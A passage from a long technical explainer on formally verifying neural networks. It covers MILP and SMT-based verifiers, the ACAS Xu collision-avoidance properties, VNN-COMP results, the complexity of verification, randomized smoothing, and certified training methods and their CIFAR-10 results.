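If the verifier keeps splitting on nodes, it eventually reaches cases where every node is fixed, and a linear program can settle each of these exactly. This kind of branch and bound is therefore complete as well as sound, but its speed depends on how many cases the bounds can settle at once. If it runs out of time, it again returns "unknown", even if only a small part of the region remains unproved.

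### Handing the problem to an optimizer

A verifier can also state the whole question as a mixed-integer linear program and give it to a commercial solver. Such a program maximizes a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode a node y = ReLU(z), whose input z is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, with one on-off variable a:

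- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)
- a is 0 or 1

If a = 1, the fourth line becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z. If a = 0, the third line becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0 and z cannot be positive. These two cases are the two pieces of the ReLU. For q, the bounds are l = −1 and u = 1. Maximizing 2x − q gives 3 when a = 1 and 2 when a = 0, so the solver returns a maximum of 3, reached at x = 2.

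To avoid trying every combination of the on-off variables, the solver first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the third and fourth lines into y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the same upper bound that linear bound propagation uses. The solver then runs its own branch and bound on the variables that came out fractional.

The encoding works well only if l and u are close to the true limits. With l = −1000 and u = 1000, the line for q would allow values of about 500. When Katz and colleagues tried the solver Gurobi on ACAS Xu networks, they used one very large constant for all these limits. Gurobi answered three of eight simple queries within a second each and timed out after four hours on the other five, probably partly because the limits were so loose.

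Tjeng and colleagues focused mainly on the limits. They first computed them by interval arithmetic, then used slower linear programs only for nodes that might still be either on or off. A node that stays on, or stays off, throughout the region needs no on-off variable. They also computed the limits for the small neighbourhood of a given image instead of for all possible images. On one classifier of handwritten digits, dropping this restriction raised the average time per image from 3.5 to 58 seconds. With the restriction, the solver needed no branching on at least half of the images.

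These savings let them verify networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, although only for small changes to given images. For one digit classifier, they found a harmful change of at most 0.1 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) for 4.38% of the test images and proved that no such change exists for the rest. An incomplete verifier would have left some images undecided. Complete verifiers also leave questions undecided when they run out of time, but they can answer more if given longer.

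### Searching for a violation

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which come from software verification, search for values that satisfy a logical formula containing arithmetic. To prove that f ≤ 3 for every x between 0 and 2, one uses the solver to search for an x in that range with f > 3. If the solver shows that no such x exists, the property holds. If it finds one, that x is a counterexample.

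The obvious way to write a ReLU in such a formula is "either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z < 0 and y = 0". With this encoding, the solver may have to check the combinations of cases across ReLUs one by one. On the same eight queries, two general SMT solvers solved none and two others solved two each. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues built for networks with ReLUs, solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds per query.

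Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, by allowing values that temporarily break the ReLU rule. For f, it might start from x = 2 and q = 0. These values satisfy all the linear conditions and give f = 4, but q should be 1. Setting q to 1 lowers f to 3, which is no longer a violation. Lowering x to 1 instead makes q = 0 correct, but f is then only 2. If repairs to the same node keep failing, Reluplex splits on it, considering the on and off cases separately. Katz and colleagues found that five repairs was a good limit. If q is on, f = x + 1, which exceeds 3 only if x exceeds 2. If q is off, x is at most 1 and f is at most 2. A violation is impossible in either case, so the property holds.

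Katz and colleagues proved this procedure sound and complete for exact arithmetic. The procedure saves work by postponing splits, many of which turn out to be unnecessary. Each split also narrows the ranges of other nodes, and splitting about 10% of the nodes often narrowed them enough to determine all the others.

### The collision-avoidance networks

The ACAS Xu prototype was the first substantial test. It has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). The system recommends the advice with the lowest score. The table lists four of the ten safety properties that Katz and colleagues tried to prove.

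| Property | Networks tried | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an intruder straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | refuted | 11.1 hours |
| With a distant and much slower intruder, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
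| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | ran out of time |

The proof about an approaching intruder took about 11 minutes per network. The search made about 1,200 splits per network on average, far fewer than the 2^300 possible patterns.

The property is narrower than its description. It covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, on a nearly opposite heading, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. The theorem does not cover an intruder at 1,400 feet. The property that Reluplex ran out of time on covers every distance up to 60,760 feet and every angle, which is part of why it was hard.

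Current tools can analyze these networks easily. The annual verification competition divides the same ten properties into 186 separate problems, with a limit of about two minutes each. In 2025 three tools, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum, solved all of them, proving 139 and refuting 47. nnenum had already done so by 2022, according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022). The problems cover the strong-turn property that Reluplex could not resolve and another property that took Reluplex an average of 2.7 hours on each network where it succeeded. Faster hardware explains some of the difference. On the first 45 problems, all of which ended in proofs, α,β-CROWN took about 8 seconds each, including about 6 seconds of start-up time.

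Current tools combine the methods described above. α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and uses a mixed-integer solver on some smaller networks. NeuralSAT uses clause learning, a technique from SMT solvers. When a combination of node states leads to a contradiction, it records the cause and avoids every later case that contains it. NNV applies its methods in order of increasing computation. It looks for a violation by running the network on sample inputs, then tries loose enclosures, then tighter ones, and finally exact analysis.

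### What a counterexample is worth

A complete verifier that refutes a property returns an input that violates it. Incomplete methods cannot guarantee this. On the range from −4 to 2, for example, the relaxation reaches its highest value of 3.33 at x = 1, where f is only 2. A verifier has to run the network on such a point before reporting it, and if the network satisfies the property there, the result shows only that the bound is too loose.

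Whether a tool finds a genuine violation depends partly on where it searches. α,β-CROWN found a violation in one ACAS Xu problem less than a second after start-up. NeuralSAT needed nearly two minutes for the same problem, and PyRAT failed to solve it.

A counterexample may reveal a fault in the network or in the property. In the "weak left" case the network was at fault, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it. The property about distant, slow intruders was refuted 35 times. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable. The property was therefore too strict, which a proof on all 36 networks would not have revealed.

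Counterexamples can also measure how robust a network is. Tjeng and colleagues had their solver search for the smallest change to an image that alters its label, which gives a distance instead of a yes or no. But one counterexample doesn't show how common the fault is. The inputs that trigger it could occupy a small, isolated part of the input space or a large region, and the two may call for different repairs. For some networks, NNV can compute the complete set of inputs that violate a property, though this takes much more computation than finding one.

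### Why retraining cancels the proof

The usual repair is to add the inputs that violate the property to the training data and train again. This changes the weights, which every step of the old proof used. Suppose retraining changes the weight on q from −1 to −0.9. Then f(2) = 4 − 0.9 = 3.1, which exceeds the limit of 3, so the property is false. If the limit had been 3.5, the property would still hold, but confirming that would require redoing the calculation.

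Retraining can also undo properties unrelated to the fault. The network with the "weak left" fault was one of the 42 for which Katz and colleagues had proved the property about an approaching intruder. Retraining it would invalidate that proof, but not the proofs for the other 41 networks.

An engineer can start the new proof from the same method, including the slopes and the list of splits. Any slope between 0 and 1 is still valid once the verifier recomputes the nodes' ranges. In principle, an engineer could also prove the property for a whole range of weights at once. For example, with a limit of 3.5, any weight on q between −1 and −0.5 is safe. However, ordinary retraining may move the weights outside such a range.

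The proofs for ACAS Xu can now be redone quickly, since the competition's time limits allow at most about six hours for all 186 problems. Redoing proofs would be much more work for a model that kept learning in service, because each update would need a new proof before it could be used. Delseny and colleagues restrict their white paper to models whose training ends before the system enters service, which they consider a reasonable first step towards certification.

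## What do verifiers need from the network?

Splitting on ReLU nodes always ends, though it may take far too long. With a curved activation function such as tanh, splitting never leaves a purely linear problem, so it isn't guaranteed to end. Other factors also affect whether a tool finishes in minutes, but the number of weights is a poor predictor.

### How a ReLU network can encode a logic formula

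Katz and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete by translating a logic problem called 3-SAT into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. No known algorithm does this quickly for every formula.

The translation needs only one hidden layer. Give each variable an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. The clause "a or not b or c" fails only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, and the node

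ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

equals 1 for those values and 0 for the other seven combinations. Let the output y₁ be 1 minus the sum of these nodes, one per clause. Then y₁ = 1 if every clause holds, and y₁ is lower otherwise.

This construction can fail when inputs lie between 0 and 1. If every input is 0.5, all the clause nodes are 0, whether or not the formula has a solution. A second output, y₂, excludes such inputs by summing ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) over all variables a. Between 0 and 1, this expression equals a up to 0.5 and 1 − a after that, so it is zero only at 0 and 1. The formula has a solution exactly when some set of inputs gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, so a verifier that can always decide whether such inputs exist can solve any 3-SAT formula. For v variables and c clauses, the network has c + 2v hidden nodes.

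Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, proved that reachability stays NP-hard even with a single layer, simple properties and very few distinct weights. Shallow networks are therefore not always easy to verify.

NP-completeness also requires that someone who knows a violation can prove it to others quickly. The violating input may be a poor proof because its coordinates might need very many digits. The on-off pattern of the nodes at that input is a better proof, because a linear program can use it to find a violating input in polynomial time. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplies a polynomial bound that was missing from the earlier argument and extends the result to every piecewise linear activation function.

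All of this concerns the worst case. The annual verification competition includes 100 networks made from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved every one in 2026.

### Curved activation functions

The sigmoid function is s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and tanh is a rescaled version of it. A property of a network that uses either is a statement about real numbers with addition, multiplication and exponentials. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides any statement built from addition, multiplication and comparison, and asked whether one exists when exponentials are also allowed. Such an algorithm would decide every such property of a sigmoid network. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved that, for a certain family of smooth activation functions, the verification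 problem is equivalent to Tarski's, which was still open when they wrote.

In practice, tools enclose the curve between straight lines, as they do with ReLU, and split the input range when the enclosure is too loose. For tanh on inputs between −2 and 2, the closest pair of parallel lines around the curve is about 0.40 apart. Splitting the range at 0 reduces the gap to 0.28 on each side, and splitting the right half again at 1 leaves gaps of about 0.08 and 0.04. Further splits shrink the gap towards zero but never close it, whereas a single split at the bend of a ReLU removes the gap entirely.

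This matters mainly when the largest output exactly equals the limit, as in the earlier proof that f never exceeds 3. A ReLU verifier can settle that case, while a verifier for tanh might keep splitting forever. If the property holds with a margin, enough splitting will prove it.

GenBaB is the part of α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, that handles such functions. It splits the range of a node's input at a chosen point, which need not be zero. It picks the node by estimating how much each candidate split would improve the bound on the network's final output, reusing linear bounds it has already computed. It picks the point from a precomputed table of the splits that give the tightest bounding lines.

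The networks in one power-grid benchmark predict settings for a grid, then use sines, cosines and sigmoids to compute how badly those settings violate the grid's constraints. The verifier α,β-CROWN either proved the property or found a counterexample for 63 of the 69 problems in 2025 and 68 in 2026.

### Transformers

Attention is harder to bound than tanh because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose p and q each lie between −1 and 1. When both are 0, their product is 0, but the best linear bounds allow anything from −1 to 1. Splitting the range of p at 0 halves the largest gap between the upper and lower bounds, from 2 to 1. An attention layer contains many such products, followed by exponentials and a division.

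The competition's benchmark for the robustness of vision transformers therefore uses tiny models, with two or three layers, three attention heads and fewer than 80,000 parameters. They classify CIFAR-10 photographs, cut into four or sixteen patches, with about 60% accuracy. Their designers, the α,β-CROWN team, also replaced layer normalization, a standard component of transformers, with batch normalization. Layer normalization divides by the standard deviation of the values it receives, which adds another division by a quantity that depends on the input. Batch normalization uses a mean and standard deviation that are fixed after training, so it is another linear map in the finished network.

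Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 125 of 200 robustness properties in 2025 and 123 in 2026, when given 100 seconds for each. The properties allow every colour value to change by 1/255.

In theory, transformers can be much harder to verify than this. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether there is any input, of any length, that a transformer accepts. No algorithm can decide this for transformers as theorists usually model them. If the transformer computes with fixed-width numbers, as real ones do, the problem becomes decidable, but some versions of it are provably harder than anything in NP. The first result doesn't apply to an image transformer, because its number of patches is fixed.

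### What the competition measures

The verification competition VNN-COMP runs every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem has a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits within a benchmark should total at most six hours. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others score proportionally, so a benchmark with 1,080 problems counts no more than one with 12. Participants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track.

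According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9 out of a possible 1,600 in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT (1,430.2) and PyRAT (1,228.4). α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the main track's 2,699 problems, or 95%.

The July 2026 competition had 13 tools and a main track of 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN won again, scoring 2,344.0 out of 2,400 and settling 94% of the problems. A newcomer called Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It settled 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it in the main track.

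The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on nine benchmarks. The third column is the number of inputs that a property allows to vary, which the organisers call the effective input dimension.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Settled in 2025 (%) | Settled in 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 100 | 100 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
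| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 100 | 95.2 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Power grids | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 91.3 | 98.6 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 100 | 100 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5 | 88.5 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5 | 61.5 |

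The percentages in the last three rows are lower than the tool would achieve on ordinary images, because those benchmarks exclude images that a simple linear bound could already certify.

Some high scores are also suspect. In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly every image with a known counterexample, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. In 2025, the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, although about 18% of those problems had counterexamples. When the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences in checking counterexamples, they counted 19 of NNV's answers as wrong, and its score on the benchmark fell from 100 to 0.

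### Why size is a poor guide

The image generators have up to 5,000 times as many parameters as the ACAS Xu networks but the same number of inputs. Each one turns a distance and four random numbers into a picture of a vehicle, and a second, attached network uses the picture to estimate that distance. The property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. A verifier can split the ranges of the five inputs rather than those of the thousands of pixels in between.

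Having few inputs also limits how many on-off patterns can occur. With one input, n nodes in a single layer bend the graph in at most n places, which leaves n + 1 pieces out of 2ⁿ conceivable patterns. With d inputs, each node cuts the space along a flat surface, and n such surfaces divide it into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six layers of 50 nodes. One layer makes at most about 2.4 million regions, and each later layer can cut every existing region into at most that many again. The total is at most about 10³⁸, a vast number but tiny beside the 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, patterns that one could write down. With 3,072 inputs and 50 nodes in a layer, the formula gives all 2⁵⁰ patterns and is no help.

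But the number of inputs doesn't explain the results on VGG-16, the largest network in the table, or on the drone controller, which has only 275 parameters and six inputs. Some of the VGG-16 properties change one pixel of a photograph, and others change all 150,528 values. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 VGG-16 problems in both years. In 2026, PyRAT settled 15 of them but only 8 of the 80 drone controller problems, though it had less than half a minute for each of the 80.

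The difficulty of verification depends on how many nodes could be either on or off within the region the property covers, and on how loosely the verifier has to bound them. A node that stays on or stays off throughout the region needs no splitting. If the region is small enough, most nodes may need no splitting, even in a huge network.

SuperSimple, a competition entry that never splits, looks for a counterexample, tries linear bounds with optimized slopes, and gives up if neither works. On a set of malware classifiers with about 4,000 inputs and up to 1.5 million parameters, it proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN could prove. On ACAS Xu, it proved only 54 of 139. The malware networks are much bigger, but the ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of distance, angle and speed, over which many nodes switch.

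ReluSplitter, a program from George Mason University, shows the same thing by changing the nodes and leaving the function alone. Suppose x lies between 1 and 2, so that ReLU(x) is always on and equals x. One could replace it with

ReLU(x − 1.5) − ReLU(1.5 − x) + 1.5,

which also equals x. Both new nodes switch at 1.5, and a verifier that encloses each one separately between lines gets a looser bound than before. ReluSplitter makes changes of this kind throughout a network. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled only 78% of a benchmark made from such networks and their originals, though it settled all of the 2026 version. The people who would use the network could not tell the two versions apart, since they give the same outputs, but a verifier may succeed on one and run out of time on the other.

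Besides adjusting the number of weights, an engineer can make a proof easier by stating the property over few inputs or a small region, using piecewise linear activation functions, and avoiding multiplication or division by quantities that depend on the input. Each of these changes has a drawback. For example, a smaller region gives a weaker guarantee, and a transformer without layer normalization is no longer the standard model.

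### Certifying a majority vote

Randomized smoothing avoids nearly all of these requirements. It runs the network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. Because it treats the network as a black box, the proof doesn't depend on the activation functions, the number of layers or whether the network uses attention.

Let g(x) be the class that the network outputs most often when we add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every value of the input x. Suppose the network outputs "cat" with probability p on noisy copies of a photograph x, where p is more than one half. Moving the photograph by δ moves every noisy copy by δ. How far can this lower the probability of "cat"?

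The worst possible network is one whose "cat" region is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with the move going towards the boundary. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests. In the direction of δ the noise is an ordinary bell curve. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The boundary then lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, so after the move the probability of "cat" is still at least

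Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This exceeds one half, and "cat" keeps its majority, as long as

‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this result in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

For comparison, the vision transformer benchmark allows changes that move an image by at most about 0.22. With σ = 0.25, a vote of 81% is enough to cover changes of that size. The calculation would be the same even if the transformer had billions of parameters.

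The argument has the form of an a priori proof because it holds for every network, whatever its weights. It shows that σΦ⁻¹(p), as a function of x, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Averaging over noise guarantees this bound, as orthogonal matrices do in a 1-Lipschitz network. The verifier must still find p for the given photograph, which is computationally demanding.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so one has to estimate it by sampling. If all n noisy copies get the answer "cat", one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). For 1,000 copies that is 0.9931, which gives a radius of 0.62 when σ = 0.25. For 100,000 copies it is 0.99993, and the radius is 0.95. A hundred times the computation makes the radius only about one and a half times as large. Brau and colleagues regard the amount of computation and the merely probabilistic guarantee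 as serious obstacles to using the method. At 99.9% confidence, up to one in every 1,000 certificates could be wrong on average.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but the network has to recognise noisier images, so engineers usually train it on them. Too much noise hides the details that distinguish one class from another.

The certificate applies to g, not to the network that casts the votes. Suppose a network answers "cat" everywhere except in a tiny region around one photograph of a cat, where it answers "dog". Almost none of the noisy copies land in that region, so g answers "cat" with a large certified radius, while the network gets the original photograph wrong. The finished system therefore benefits from the proof only if it holds the vote every time it gives an answer. Even then, a vote with a limited number of copies can differ from g's answer when the classes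 are nearly tied.

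## Can training make a later proof easier?

A network's weights partly determine how easy it is to verify, and training sets those weights. Certified training uses this by including a bound on the network's worst-case behaviour in the training loss. This shapes the model in advance, as a design constraint does, but does not guarantee that any property holds. A verifier must still check the finished weights, so the proof is a posteriori.

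Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered by an attack, does not make proofs easy enough. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a network this way on CIFAR-10 photographs, allowing the attack to change each colour value by up to 2/255. The network still classified 72% of the test images correctly under strong attack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

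### A loss made from intervals

Suppose a classifier has two classes, and the correct class leads the other by

m(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1.8.

This is the network f from earlier with a bias added. The usual training loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the lead, so the loss falls as the lead grows. At the training example x = 1.5, the lead is 0.7 and the loss is 0.40.

To train for robustness to changes of up to 0.5, one computes the loss from the lowest lead that interval arithmetic allows:

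1. The input x lies between 1 and 2.
2. ReLU(x) therefore lies between 1 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) between 0 and 1.
3. The lead is at least 2·1 − 1 − 1.8 = −0.8.
4. The interval loss is log(1 + e^0.8), or 1.17.

The true lowest lead is 0.2, at x = 1, which gives a loss of 0.60. The answer is therefore robust, but the intervals are too loose to prove it. An interval loss below log 2, about 0.69, would mean that the lowest lead computed from the intervals is positive, which would prove robustness for this example.

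The network ReLU(x) − 0.8 also computes x − 0.8 for inputs between 1 and 2, so it has the same ordinary loss as the first network. But for this second network, interval arithmetic gives the exact lowest lead of 0.2, and the interval loss is only 0.60. Training on the interval loss therefore favours the second network.

The first network has looser intervals because its two nodes partly cancel. Raising x by 0.1 adds 0.2 through one node and subtracts 0.1 through the other. The lead changes by 0.1, but interval arithmetic allows for a change of 0.3. Reducing the interval loss tends to remove such cancellation, and without it even crude interval bounds are tight. Mao and colleagues measure tightness by dividing the width of the best possible bounds by the width of the interval bounds. The result is 1/3 for the first network and 1 for the second.

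In a deep network with random initial weights, the intervals can grow so wide that the loss is useless. The usual remedies, described in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), are to start from specially scaled weights and raise the radius gradually from zero. A bigger drawback is that many useful functions rely on cancellation. In the CTBench comparison, a network trained normally classified 91.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while one trained on the interval loss for a radius of 2/255 classified only 67.5% correctly.

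### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Training on tighter bounds often gives worse results, even though it should reduce accuracy less. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same network on handwritten digits with several kinds of bound, allowing each pixel to change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Interval training certified 86.8% of the test images, compared with 70.2% for CROWN's linear bounds and 69.8% for zonotopes, although both are usually much tighter than intervals on a given network.

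A method whose bounds are always at least as tight as another's can certify every network that the other can, so its best network must be at least as good. If training with the tighter method gives a worse network, the problem must be in the search for good weights. Jovanović and colleagues proposed that tighter bounds produce a loss that gradient steps do not minimize well.

One cause is sudden jumps in the bound. An example is ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and training adjusts w. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line of slope 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller enclosed area. As w rises past 0, CROWN switches from slope 0 to slope 1, and the lower bound drops from 1 to almost 0. The gradient on either side does not reflect this drop. The interval bound, ReLU(w − 1) + 1, has no jumps.

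Zonotope bounds are also continuous, but their slopes depend on the weights in a complicated way. Interval bounds are piecewise linear in the first layer's weights, whereas a zonotope bound is a ratio of polynomials in those weights. With three linear layers of 100 nodes, the degree could be as high as 60,000. A loss that uses such bounds can have many poor local optima.

Different bounds differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause. A more convincing experiment by Jovanović and colleagues widened the intervals before every ReLU, either by a constant amount or by a smaller amount that jumped as the weights changed. Training with a constant of 2 certified 73.4% of the images. The version with a few jumps was tighter and certified 78.3%. The version with the most jumps was also tighter than the constant one, but it certified only 11.3%, about what guessing would achieve.

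Balauca, Müller and colleagues removed the jumps by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights (*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, 2024). In one test, this raised the certified accuracy of a network trained with CROWN's bounds from 90.0% to 91.9%, compared with 91.2% for ordinary interval training. Training with tight bounds can therefore produce good networks if the optimizer can minimize the resulting loss, although the leading methods for ReLU networks still use intervals.

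### Mixing attacks with intervals

An attack finds one bad input, so the loss at that input is at most the true worst loss. The interval loss is at least the true worst loss. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two:

(1 − α)·(loss under attack) + α·(interval loss).

In the example above, a successful attack finds x = 1, where the loss is 0.60. With α = 0.1, the average is 0.9·0.60 + 0.1·1.17, or about 0.66.

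SABR uses intervals on a small box around the input the attack found. In this example, a box with a tenth of the full radius, kept inside the allowed region, runs from 1 to 1.1. Intervals then give a lowest lead of 2·1 − 0.1 − 1.8 = 0.1, and the loss is 0.64. Because the box is small, cancellation loosens the bound less.

Neither loss is a reliable upper bound on the true worst-case loss, since a worse input may lie outside SABR's box and an average can fall below the true value. This cannot lead to a false proof, because the verifier checks the trained weights over the whole region and does not use the training loss.

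The best value of α can be very small. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) used a similar loss on TinyImageNet and tried values of α from 0.0005 to 0.05. As they reduced α, ordinary and certified accuracy both rose at first, but below a certain point certified accuracy fell sharply.

At small radii, the best networks therefore lack tight interval bounds and need a strong verifier. Kaulen and colleagues cite MTL-IBP results in which an incomplete verifier certified 51.4% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, while branch and bound certified 63.2%. At 8/255, branch and bound raised the share only from 34.6% to 35.4%.

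### Leaving fewer ReLUs to split

Verifiers don't need to split on stable ReLUs, which stay on or stay off throughout the region. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable ReLUs by running networks on 50 noisy copies of each input. On handwritten digits at a radius of 0.1, interval training left about a third as many unstable ReLUs as a leading form of adversarial training.

Training can also target stability more directly. IBP-R adds a penalty to adversarial training based on the area of the ReLU relaxations. If a node's input lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its relaxation is the smallest convex region that encloses the ReLU, a triangle of area −lu/2. The area is 0.5 for l = −1 and u = 1, and about 0.1 for l = −0.1 and u = 1.9. It reaches zero when the node can no longer switch.

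De Palma (2026) compared IBP-R with SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. Their ordinary accuracies were almost equal, at 79.6% and 79.4%, but IBP-R certified 60.8% of the images and SABR 63.5%. Making nodes stable also limits what the network can represent, because a node that is always on is linear and one that is always off contributes nothing.

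### Results on CIFAR-10

The radii here are in the maximum norm, which limits the change to each colour value separately. A certificate at 2/255 therefore covers a slight brightening of the whole image that a Euclidean certificate at 36/255 does not cover.

The first five rows of the table come from CTBench, which trained every method on the same seven-layer network and tuned each one systematically. The "retuned" rows are from Kaulen and colleagues, who searched more widely for good training settings. They published two settings for each method and radius, and the table gives the one with the higher certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP computes the inner bounds with intervals and the final ones with CROWN.

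CC-Dist (De Palma, 2026) and AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues, 2026) also train the network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher". CC-Dist trains it to match the teacher's internal features, and AD-CERT trains it to match the teacher's class probabilities. SortNet is a 1-Lipschitz network rather than a ReLU network. All figures are percentages.

| Training method | Ordinary, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Ordinary, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
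|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 88.7 | about 0 | 78.7 | about 0 |
| Intervals only | 67.5 | 56.0 | 48.5 | 35.3 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6 | 57.1 | 48.3 | 32.6 |
| SABR | 77.9 | 63.6 | 52.7 | 35.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 35.4 |
| Intervals only, retuned | 69.2 | 56.0 | 51.0 | 35.4 |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 76.3 | 60.9 | 52.5 | 34.4 |
| SABR, retuned | 80.2 | 64.4 | 54.9 | 35.0 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.9 | 64.5 | 54.2 | 35.3 |
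| CC-Dist | 81.6 | 64.4 | 55.2 | 35.1 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| SortNet | 67.7 | 56.9 | 54.8 | 40.4 |

At a radius of 2/255, mixing attacks with intervals greatly improved both ordinary and certified accuracy. At 8/255, it raised ordinary accuracy by several points but hardly changed certified accuracy. The differences among the newest methods are also small. Kaulen and colleagues found that repeating training with different random seeds could give a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points, about the size of AD-CERT's lead at either radius.

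The figures are probably also somewhat too high. Researchers in this field commonly choose training settings based on results on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they chose settings using separate images instead, the results were worse in nearly every case.

At 8/255, a better verifier could raise the certified accuracy of AD-CERT's network by at most 0.9 points, because the network withstood a strong attack on only 36.7% of the images. The teacher it learned from withstood the attack on 42.0% and had an ordinary accuracy of 73.6%, compared with 53.7% for AD-CERT's network. Most of the loss therefore comes from making the network provable. Because SortNet leads at this radius, De Palma suggested that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation there.

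### What intervals can prove in principle

Suppose a network must put the point 0 in one class and the points −2 and 2 in the other. With boundaries at −1 and 1, all three answers are robust to any change smaller than 1. The following network has those boundaries for every c from 0 up to, but not including, 1:

g(x) = ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(−x − c) − (1 − c).

The function g is negative between −1 and 1 and positive outside. For a radius r greater than c around 0, interval arithmetic calculates the upper bound on g as if both ReLUs could reach r − c at once. That bound is 2(r − c) − (1 − c), which is negative only if r is less than (1 + c)/2. Interval arithmetic can therefore prove that the answer at 0 is robust only at radii below 0.5 when c = 0, and below 0.95 when c = 0.9.

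For any given radius below 1, one can choose a c that makes the proof work, but no single c works for all of these radii, even though the answers are robust at every one. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) that this problem is general. For any network that classifies three points, there is a true robustness statement about those points that interval analysis cannot prove.

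Jovanović and colleagues cite a positive theorem from 2020 that networks certified with intervals can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. This is compatible with the negative theorem, which is that for any given network, there is a statement about it that intervals cannot prove. The positive theorem allows the network to be chosen after the required precision is set, whereas in the negative theorem the statement is chosen after the network.

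The positive theorem does not guarantee that training will find a suitable network, or that such a network will have large margins. In the example, g(0) is −(1 − c), so the margin at 0 shrinks towards zero as the provable radius approaches 1.

### A network with its own cheap bound

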